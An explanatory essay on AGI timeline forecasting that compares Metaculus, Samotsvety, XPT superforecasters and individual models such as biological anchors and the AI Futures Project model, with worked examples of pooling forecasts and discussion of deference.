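# Aggregate forecasts and individual models of when AGI will arrive: Metaculus, Samotsvety and the superforecasters

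## Why might a pooled forecast beat one person's model?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. Ideally it gives a probability for each year, but most people quote only the median, which is the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Forecasters disagree about what would count as AGI, so a date means little without a definition. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another.

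Someone who needs a date for AGI, say to choose a career, can use an aggregate forecast or an individual model. An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts into one, such as the median answer on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, or the pooled view of Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records. An individual model is an explicit calculation by one author or small team from stated assumptions. Using either in place of one's own judgment, wholly or in part, is deference. Few people can avoid deferring, because almost nobody has time to build a timeline from scratch.

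Much of the trust in pooled forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on questions such as whether a certain leader would lose office by a certain date. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by pooling its members' forecasts and giving the better forecasters more weight. Each year it named roughly the most accurate 2% of its members "superforecasters". Most of them stayed near the top in later years, which luck alone would not explain. But they earned the name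 mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year, and AGI is a different sort of question. On AGI questions, their obvious rivals are domain experts, whom organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject rather than their forecasting record.

### What averaging does to error

Pooling rests on an identity that holds for any set of numbers. Call the individual forecasts x, their mean m and the true year T. Then:

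(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − m)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. This follows from writing each person's error as (x − m) + (m − T), where x is their forecast, m is the average forecast and T is the true value, then squaring it and averaging over everyone. The cross term drops out because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

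Suppose three people forecast 2035, 2045 and 2060. Their mean is about 2046.7.

| | Squared error if AGI arrives in 2040 | Squared error if AGI arrives in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 2035 | 25 | 25 |
| Forecast of 2045 | 25 | 225 |
| Forecast of 2060 | 400 | 900 |
| Average of the three errors | 150 | 383 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 106 | 106 |
| Error of the mean forecast | 44 | 278 |

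If AGI arrives in 2040, some of the forecasts are too early and others too late, so much of the error cancels when they are averaged. The mean's squared error is 44, compared with an average of 150 for the individual forecasts. Even so, two of the three people beat the mean. The identity guarantees only that the mean's squared error is no larger than the participants' average, which is useful mainly to a reader who cannot tell in advance which participant to trust.

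If AGI arrives in 2030, all three forecasts are too late. Pooling still gives a squared error 106 lower than the individual forecasters' average, but the pooled forecast's squared error is 278. The forecaster who said 2035 does far better, with a squared error of 25.

Adding more people to a pool reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose each person's error has a shared part, which makes every forecast seven years too late, and a private part that is independent from person to person and has a standard deviation of ten years. One person's expected squared error is 49 + 100 = 149. For the mean of ten people it is 49 + 10 = 59, and for the mean of a thousand it is 49.1. The typical error therefore falls from about twelve years to just under eight with ten people, and only to about seven with a thousand. Metaculus uses a median and Samotsvety pools odds, so this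 arithmetic for the mean does not apply to them exactly, but if everyone's forecast is too late, any sensible way of combining the forecasts will be too late as well.

A pooled forecast's advantage over one person's model depends largely on how independent the forecasters are and how good that person's method is.

### How an individual model produces a date

The most influential model of the early 2020s was biological anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The forecast rests mainly on two estimates: how much computation it would take to train such a system, and how fast the amount developers can afford is growing.

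Cotra based her estimates of the computation needed on biological quantities, or anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists them: the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, the computation evolution performed to produce the brain, and the sizes of the brain and the genome as guides to how large a model must be. For the size-based anchors, she also had to assume how long a stretch of thinking the system must master at a time, from seconds to years. The estimates run from about 10^24 arithmetic operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 at the high end of the evolution anchor. She weighted and combined them into one probability distribution.

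To estimate the supply of effective compute, she multiplied three trends: how much money developers will spend on training, how many operations a dollar buys, and how much more each operation achieves as algorithms improve. She took the chance of transformative AI by a given year to be the share of the weighted requirements that effective compute would meet by then. Her median was around 2050.

A simplified version of Cotra's Bio Anchors model shows how much its forecast depends on the growth rate of compute. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. If AGI requires 10^35, twelve orders of magnitude more, effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year would close the gap in 22 years. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take 12. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Cotra expected roughly the lower rate, and the higher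 one is an estimate from later data.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thinks that trends in current AI capabilities give better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its model begins with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI completes about half the time. The simplest forecast extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for AI to replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. Going from an eight-hour task to one of 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes eight doublings, which is under three years at four months per doubling and nearly five years at seven months. Nobody has measured which horizon is the right target, and tripling the assumed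 target adds about 1.6 doublings.

*AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* then adjusts the straight-line trend. Growth in chips, investment and staff may slow, which would delay the milestone. AI that speeds up AI research would bring it forward. Doublings may also get easier, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon. The model draws each quantity from a range and repeats the calculation many times, which gives a spread of dates rather than a single one. Two other measures for the coding milestone, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, were added in the summer of 2026.

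Once coding is automated, the next stage is for AI to acquire research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows progress. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. AI then improves AI, at a pace that depends on whether the systems get better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. In some runs superintelligence follows within months, and in others progress stalls until more computing power is available. The model also estimates when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the milestone closest to AGI as most people use the word. Its developers call their translation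 from research ability to general ability very rough.

### The case for deferring to a pool

A March 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, lists the usual reasons. Experts know things that an outsider cannot work out by reasoning alone. Aggregates and prediction markets have beaten individuals, including clever ones who expected to do better. And the less someone knows about a field, the less able they are to judge their own reasoning about it. Aggregates and prediction markets do have a good track record, but it comes mostly from questions that were resolved quickly. In its review of timelines, Epoch AI similarly said that Metaculus had performed strongly in general but that its accuracy on long-range questions about AI was unclear.

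I would not rest the case on track records alone, some deferrers might say, and the models themselves supply a better argument.

A complicated calculation can depend on one or two inputs that its author hardly examined. The blogger Nostalgebraist made this complaint about biological anchors early on. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and she based her figure for it largely on one paper about image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the model's error to that figure. A model's structure matters as much as its inputs. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved about ten years earlier.

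The AI Futures Project is open about the same weakness. Only some of its parameter values rest on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Between April and December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, more because of improvements to the model than because of developments in AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone who had planned around any one of these dates would have had to replan within months.

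Models also tend to give too narrow a spread. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, criticised biological anchors for treating quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as fixed values instead of ranges. A model's output also doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong, so forecasters have to adjust for that by hand. In December 2025, Lifland's own parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

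Relying on one model is also risky because models can disagree by centuries. Epoch AI's review, with forecasts from 2022, covered five explicit models of transformative or general AI. Biological anchors had the earliest median, 2052. Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which sets aside how AI works and treats the years of research since 1956 as a series of failed trials, had a median after 2100. A model that counted the insights still missing had a median beyond the year 3000. The five judgment-based forecasts in the same review, three of them pooled, had medians between 2039 and 2060. The definitions differ somewhat, and agreement doesn't prove accuracy, but a reader's choice of forecast mattered much less among these five than among the models.

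### The case against

Forecasters might agree because they all have good evidence, or because they listen to each other. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected the latter. People hear many others report similar dates and count each report as separate evidence, when all of it may trace back to the same ten or so people. This makes them more confident than the evidence justifies.

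Economists call the extreme case an information cascade. Suppose a hundred people say in turn whether AGI will arrive before 2040. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and each hears the earlier answers. If the first two people follow their clues and agree, the third should go along with them even against her own clue, because two clues outweigh one, and everyone after her should do the same. There is a one in nine chance that the first two clues are both wrong, and then all hundred people are wrong. If they had answered without hearing each other, the chance of a wrong majority would have been well under one in a thousand. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades like this in the laboratory, as a commenter under Clarke's post pointed out. The same commenter thought that people often defer without noticing, because they hear a date along with technical reasons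 for it and believe the reasons persuaded them when they really just trusted the speaker.

A little evidence on who copies whom comes from an October 2022 survey of 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023). When asked whom they deferred to most, respondents named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk. Respondents deferred to Metaculus less than Clarke had expected. They chose to take part, and people may be embarrassed to admit they have no view of their own, so the true amount of deference could well be higher. Clarke also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together in part of the analysis because they relied on similar arguments.

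Forecasters who work separately can still share an error if they rely on the same source. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called that report the biggest single reason they now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, described many other people revising their timelines in response to it. These revisions may all be right, but if METR's estimate is off, it will skew the forecasts in the same direction, and averaging them will not remove the error. Models can also overlap. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) builds on the AI Futures Project's model with deliberately conservative assumptions, so it is a useful check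 on the original's more speculative parts but a poor choice as a second, independent forecast.

A percentage alone also doesn't show what evidence it rests on, which a reader needs to know to combine it with anything else. Suppose three people each start at even odds and end up 70% confident that AGI will arrive before 2035. If they used separate evidence, their odds multiply, and someone who learns all three forecasts should be about 93% confident. If they all read the same report, that person should still be 70% confident.

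Reasons also let people disagree usefully, or change course when something happens. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, could identify the exact step he doubted in the AI Futures Project's forecast, which was the step from superhuman AI research to expert-level AI in everything else. People with long timelines expect that step to be delayed by the need for data from outside AI research, and METR's report has no evidence on it. A median doesn't include steps that a reader could dispute in this way. Forecasters can also use an explicit model to check their own intuitions. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's intuition favoured an earlier date than his model did, and he mostly went with the model.

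Deferring to a pooled forecast also depends on other people forming their own. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* argues that prediction markets and surveys are only as good as the independence of their participants. A participant who enters the current median adds a vote but no information. Copying the crowd may well be the best policy for one person planning a career, but if everybody does it, the crowd's forecast stops responding to new evidence.

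A reader who defers to others still has to judge whom to defer to. Picking superforecasters favours track record, while picking the heads of AI companies favours inside knowledge, so in the essay's words there "exists no neutral deferring". The choice matters because informed people still disagree widely. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

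Clarke's remedy is that anyone who reports a timeline should say where it came from. It is fine to say "I just defer to Cotra", or to say that you spent half an hour putting your own numbers into her model. Forecasters can also keep two figures, an independent impression from their own reasoning and an all-things-considered view that also takes account of what others think. They can then pool the independent impressions, which keeps their errors as separate as possible, and act on the all-things-considered view. One of Clarke's commenters observed that in practice the two figures influence each other. A person who has often heard "2040" from Cotra may find it hard to say what they would have thought without her.

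## What have Metaculus and Samotsvety forecast, and how much weight do they deserve?

Metaculus pools forecasts from anyone who signs up, and its predicted date for AGI moves from week to week. Samotsvety polled its own members, eleven in September 2022 and eight in January 2023, and most had studied the same long report on AI risk beforehand.

### How Metaculus computes its date

On a date question, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates and can revise the forecast at any time. Metaculus averages everyone's latest forecasts, giving more weight to newer ones. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the nth gets a weight proportional to e^√n. The headline date is the median of the averaged distribution. Metaculus excludes forecasts by bots. It also hides the community's answer when a question first opens so that the earliest guesses don't anchor later ones.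 After that, people can see the current median before they enter a forecast, so their forecasts are not independent.

The stricter of the two main AGI questions has about 1,900 forecasters, but under this weighting formula the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half the weight. This keeps the date current, because a forecast from 2021 that its owner never updated hardly counts, but it also lets a burst of attention move the date a long way. In April 2022 the median on the easier question fell six years, to 2036. A commenter under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) noted that about 60 people had joined the question within a few days, enlarging the crowd by about 20%, and suspected that hype about new AI papers had brought them in. If none of the 300 or so earlier forecasters had updated, the newcomers would have had about four fifths of the weight.

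### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

A user called Anthony posted the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), in January 2020. The stricter one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August. Manifold, a play-money prediction site, has a copy of the stricter question with the full criteria. Both questions require a single system to pass four tests.

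| | Weakly general AI | General AI (stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam-style questions |
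| Maths or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark with one answer each |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot body |

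The stricter question can also resolve without a full demonstration, if the developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote that it does.

The medians below for early 2020, early 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's news article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Those for October 2022 come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post about a forecasting tournament held that year. The February 2026 median comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The rest come from Metaculus itself. The Decoder dates the 2057 figure only to "a year ago", but the 2042 figure it gives alongside it, for the easier question, must be from before the drop of April 2022.

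| Date of forecast | Median, weakly general AI | Median, general AI (stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023, after the release of GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – |
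| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| 6 December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

The median date for the stricter question changed most between early 2022 and 2023, when it became about 26 years earlier. Since then it has moved in both directions. The December 2026 date on Metaculus is only eleven days later than the one from February 2025, but in between the median became more than three years later and then returned.

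A three-year swing is less alarming given how wide the forecast is. In February 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus community's probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038. By the second half of 2026, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036, which means the community gave even odds that the true date lay outside that window of about eight and a half years.

### Do the criteria track AGI?

80,000 Hours says the stricter definition is both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because it requires a robot to build a model Ferrari, and robotics lags behind the rest of AI. A system could do most remote jobs, or speed up scientific research, while no robot can yet build the model. The definition is too loose because its four tests don't cover original scientific ideas or projects that take weeks, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to replace most office workers.

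The Turing test can also delay resolution for reasons that have little to do with ability. A judge can expose most chatbots by asking for something their developers have trained them to refuse. A company would have to build a system that poses as human, and somebody would have to organise the test.

The Atari test in the easier question shows how far the criteria can be from what people care about. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed. He credited GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only *Montezuma's Revenge*. But those are three different models, and the question requires one system. AI companies also rarely disclose how many SAT papers were in the training data, and they have little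 commercial reason to teach a chatbot a platform game from 1984, so the date depends partly on whether anyone tries to meet the criteria.

Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), gives a rough idea of how much the extra tests matter, because it includes no robot or benchmark tests. Its median in August 2025 was March 2029. In October 2025, the median on the four-part question was June 2033, about four years later. The Turing test question had only 174 forecasters, so some of the gap may come from differences in who answered.

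In April 2026, traders on a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the first system to satisfy the stricter criteria falling short of AGI. I wouldn't rely much on this to judge which of the two errors is larger, because a handful of people are betting play money on a verdict that the market's creator will give. It is safer to treat a Metaculus date as a forecast of when a system will pass these particular tests. Even that assumes the forecasters read the criteria and didn't just answer with their own idea of AGI.

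### Samotsvety's two forecasts

Eli Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere started Samotsvety as a team on a forecasting site now called INFER, and later invited others with strong records. In September 2022 Samotsvety published forecasts from eleven members. Some of the questions came from the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder. The foundation defined AGI as AI systems that transform the world as profoundly as cheap AI able to do all human work would.

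| Question, September 2022 | All eleven | Five who were new to effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The takeover forecast assumes that no other catastrophe comes first. Lifland reported the five separately because of a worry about in-group bias. Before joining Samotsvety, they had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and in which many consider AI risk a top priority. The five thought AGI this century slightly more likely than the whole group did but gave a takeover little more than half the probability, so the gap on risk doesn't come from a belief that AGI is far off. Since the five are part of the eleven,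 they presumably differed from the other six by more than the table shows.

Members' estimates of the chance of a takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, even though the members with the lowest and highest estimates had read much of the same material. The pooled figure of 25% is a fair compromise, but it isn't a consensus among skilled forecasters.

In January 2023, eight Samotsvety members forecast AGI again at Epoch AI's request. Samotsvety (2023) gives a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median of 2041. In September 2022 the group had given a 32% chance by late 2042, so its timeline seems to have shortened considerably in four months.

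Some of that change reflects new thinking by the members, who said they had spent more time on the question and with the latest AI systems. They had also moved away from general formulas that infer the chance of success from past failures, and towards thinking through AI progress year by year. But the definition of AGI had changed too. In January, it meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge, who could consult experts. A machine might pass such a test years before AI transforms the economy, so we can't tell from the two forecasts how much anyone's view moved.

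Samotsvety's definition also differs from the one in Metaculus's four-part question, although 80,000 Hours lists the two as the same. Samotsvety's definition doesn't include robotics, so its forecast of 2041 is more comparable to the forecast on the Turing-test question, which was 2029 in August 2025.

### Pooling the eight forecasts

The eight probabilities for AGI by 2030 were 0.39, 0.28, 0.26, 0.35, 0.40, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.23. One way to combine them is the geometric mean of odds, which takes three steps.

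1. Turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.20 becomes 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The eight odds are about 0.64, 0.39, 0.35, 0.54, 0.67, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.30.
2. Multiply the odds together, which gives about 0.00115, and take the eighth root, which is 0.43.
3. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.43/1.43 = 0.30.

The ordinary average is 0.305, which Samotsvety rounds to 31%. The method makes almost no difference here because the eight people roughly agreed.

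The choice of average matters more when one forecast is extreme. Suppose the most sceptical forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 20%. The ordinary average would fall only to 28%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 18%, because moving from 20% to 0.1% cuts the odds by a factor of about 250. This sensitivity is useful if the sceptic has good evidence, but it lets a careless forecast distort the result. In September 2022, when the answers were much further apart, Lifland removed the highest and lowest forecast on each question before pooling the rest.

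The median date also depends on how the members' forecasts are combined. Samotsvety's 2041 is the mean of the eight members' medians, which run from 2034 to 2060. The median of those eight dates is 2038. Epoch AI fitted a curve to each member's forecast, pooled the curves by odds and got 2043.

### Who deserves more weight?

When Lifland published the 2022 forecasts, he also ranked whose views on existential risk from AI he would defer to. He put individuals first if they had good judgement and had spent a great deal of time on the question, such as Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report most Samotsvety members had read or skimmed. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts came second and those of superforecasters third. AI experts with good judgement who hadn't thought about the question for long came fourth, though he was unsure where they belonged. He gave little weight to anything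 else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers.

Lifland's main complaint about Metaculus was that it rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done at least as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. He also disliked that it pools all participants instead of selecting for skill. He admitted that he was biased in favour of his own team over superforecasters. The ranking reflects one forecaster's judgement that time spent on a question matters more than the size of the crowd, and he offered no scores to support it.

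Epoch AI reached a milder version of the same view. For its 2023 review, eight staff members divided a total weight of 1 among five judgement-based forecasts, according to how likely they thought each was to be well calibrated. Samotsvety received 0.40 on average, Metaculus 0.23, Cotra 0.17, Holden Karnofsky 0.12 and a large survey of AI researchers 0.08. Seven of the eight gave Samotsvety more weight than Metaculus, but the weights for Samotsvety ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. Epoch AI attributed the high weights for both to its staff's familiarity with them and trust in their forecasting ability, though both earned their reputation on questions other than when AGI will arrive.

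The choice between Metaculus and Samotsvety hardly mattered for dates at the time, because the review's medians for the two were only four years apart. It matters a great deal for risk. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, while Samotsvety's 2022 figure for an existential catastrophe was 38%. Samotsvety's figure covers more outcomes, such as humanity permanently losing control, and has no five-year limit, but I doubt that these differences explain the whole gap. Extinction is also a special problem for Metaculus, because forecasters can't receive points for predicting it correctly if no one survives.

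Samotsvety's own caveats should lower the weight its forecasts get. Its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within twelve months. Members chose whether to take part in the AGI forecasts, so those who already found AI important may have been more likely to join. Some had come to the group through social connections, which Lifland said tilted it towards effective altruism. About five of the eleven forecasters had some expertise in AI. Most of the eleven had read Carlsmith, so they may share his mistakes.

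The best evidence for Metaculus comes from *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, in which an employee of the site compared the whole community's forecasts on yes-or-no questions with forecasts pooled from only the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best past records. The smaller groups never clearly beat the full community, and they did worse on average on questions with at least 100 forecasters. This counts against Lifland's second complaint, that Metaculus lets everybody in.

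The study is less informative about Samotsvety, because its elite forecasters were not a team and had not met to discuss anything. The author treats groups that collaborate extensively as a separate case. The large crowd also had an advantage because someone was always updating, while forecasts from a few experts can go stale. The author suspected that results might be quite different for questions with a range of answers, such as those about AGI.

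*Less Noise, More Truth*, published by Metaculus, reports that the site's community forecast beat 99.5% of entrants in a large prediction contest in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. AI has been harder to forecast. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, all of Metaculus, checked 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On 88 questions with numerical or date answers, they found an error score of 0.096, better than the 0.172 from spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. But they warned that a good record across such questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one, and most of the questions were about much smaller things than AGI. The advantage also seems to shrink for forecasts made further ahead. Metaculus could score only 13 yes-or-no AI questions a year before they resolved, and on those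 the community did no better than answering 50% every time.

As of December 2026, Metaculus's date is more current than Samotsvety's, which dates from January 2023, before GPT-4 came out. Samotsvety's members might well give a different answer today. Metaculus's date is a reasonable starting point if the reader considers the full spread of forecasts and remembers that the question requires a system to assemble a model Ferrari. On the danger from AI, I would give Samotsvety more weight than Metaculus, because its members worked through the arguments and Metaculus can't reward a correct forecast of extinction. But I would use Samotsvety's range as well as its 25%, and pay close attention to the 14% from the five members from outside the movement.

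## Why did superforecasters expect AGI later and fear it less than domain experts?

The large group of superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) expected AGI much later than Metaculus did and were far less worried about AI than Samotsvety. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, who had co-led the Good Judgment Project, runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger.

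The XPT had 169 participants. Of these, 89 must have been superforecasters and 80 experts, because the results that Rose Hadshar published with the institute include AI-risk forecasts from 88 superforecasters. Some of the institute's posts, including *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, swap the two numbers. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The rest worked on other threats, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics, or on existential risk in general.

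### How the tournament worked

Karger describes the design in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 interview. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone had to forecast the main risks to humanity for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, so each of those received far fewer answers.

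Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash. For questions that resolve soon, the institute set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. Few people will try harder today for a bonus they may not live to collect, so for 2100 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how closely they predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers hoped that having to guess what careful people would conclude would make participants think carefully too.

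Karger's team had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public with questions that soon resolved. It paid one third of them for accuracy and another third for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave the rest no incentive. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. Nobody knows whether this carries over to questions about 2100. Moreover, the medians the institute published summarize participants' own forecasts, but on the long-run questions participants were rewarded only for predicting other people's answers.

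### The risk forecasts

In the XPT, an AI catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives each group's median.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
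| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and experts of all kinds gave 6%. For a catastrophe from any cause, superforecasters gave 9% and experts gave 20%.

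The superforecasters still took the risk from AI seriously. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How much later did they expect AGI?

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
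|---|---|---|
| Median date for an AI that passes four tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2100 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 9% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 46% |
| AI can fully replace human labour by 2070, or has transformed the world as much | 13% | 20% |

The four tests allow an unusually close comparison with Metaculus. The XPT used versions of the Turing test, the exam-style questions and the programming problems from Metaculus's stricter question, but replaced the model Ferrari with *Montezuma's Revenge* from the easier one, so its difficulty lies between those of the two Metaculus questions. On 31 October 2022, the day XPT participants stopped updating, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the stricter one. The superforecasters' date was therefore at least twenty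 years later than either Metaculus median, although their task was probably easier than the stricter question's.

Even the XPT's experts, who forecast AGI in 2046, expected it later than Metaculus users did. So the disagreement over dates wasn't simply between AI experts and forecasters. One possible reason for the earlier Metaculus date is that users choose which questions to answer, and those who expect AGI soon may find this one more interesting.

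The expert figures come from very few people. Nine AI experts gave a date for the four tests, though the wider group of about two dozen experts from all fields had the same median. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. The median for 2030 was 3% among the dozen or so experts from all fields who answered it.

The last row of the table comes from a survey that 78 of the superforecasters and 23 of the AI experts completed after the tournament. The two groups' answers are much closer there, and both groups look more sceptical. The superforecasters expected a system to pass the four tests by 2060, yet gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070. Their answers also weren't fully coherent. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070,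 but only 3% for the same thing before 2100, although the chance can't fall when the period is extended. About 26% of them put AGI by 2070 at even odds or better, while 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Their 2060 date is therefore best read as an answer to one question about four tests, not as a settled view of when AI will transform the world.

The institute also put some of the superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's biological anchors model, while keeping her estimates of how much computation transformative AI would need. This gave a chance of about 3% that developers could afford that computation by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100, compared with 8%, 46% and 78% in Cotra's 2020 forecast. The implied median was about 2080, while Cotra's was 2050 in the original model and 2040 in her 2022 update.

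Since the requirements were the same, the difference must come from how fast the superforecasters expected affordable computation to grow. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* covers a similar exercise with a model from Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI used 34% to 91%. Over ten years, growth of 11% roughly triples spending, 34% multiplies it by 19, and 91% by more than 600. But the XPT's experts expected only 6% to 20% a year, so this input explains little of why their timelines were shorter than the superforecasters'.

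### Is the gap about timing or about danger?

Superforecasters might have feared AI less simply because they expected AGI later. Survey participants also estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070, which allows a rough check of this explanation.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
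| The two multiplied | 0.13% | 1.2% | 9 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, forecast directly by people who took the survey | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |

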